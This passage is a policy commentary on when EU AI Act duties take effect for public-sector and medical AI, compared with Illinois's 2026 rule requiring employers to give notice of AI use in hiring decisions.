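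Asylum seekers and others who deal with public authorities may have to wait until August 2030 for the Act's duties to apply to older systems in public use. Patients must wait until August 2028 for its duties on AI in medical devices, although medical device law already protects them against many of the physical dangers.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and the state prohibits uses that result in discrimination. The notice requirement took effect without a harmonised technical standard. Europeans are still waiting for such protection under the AI Act. European data protection law also requires companies to disclose some automated decisions, but it does not always cover software that only ranks candidates for a human recruiter.
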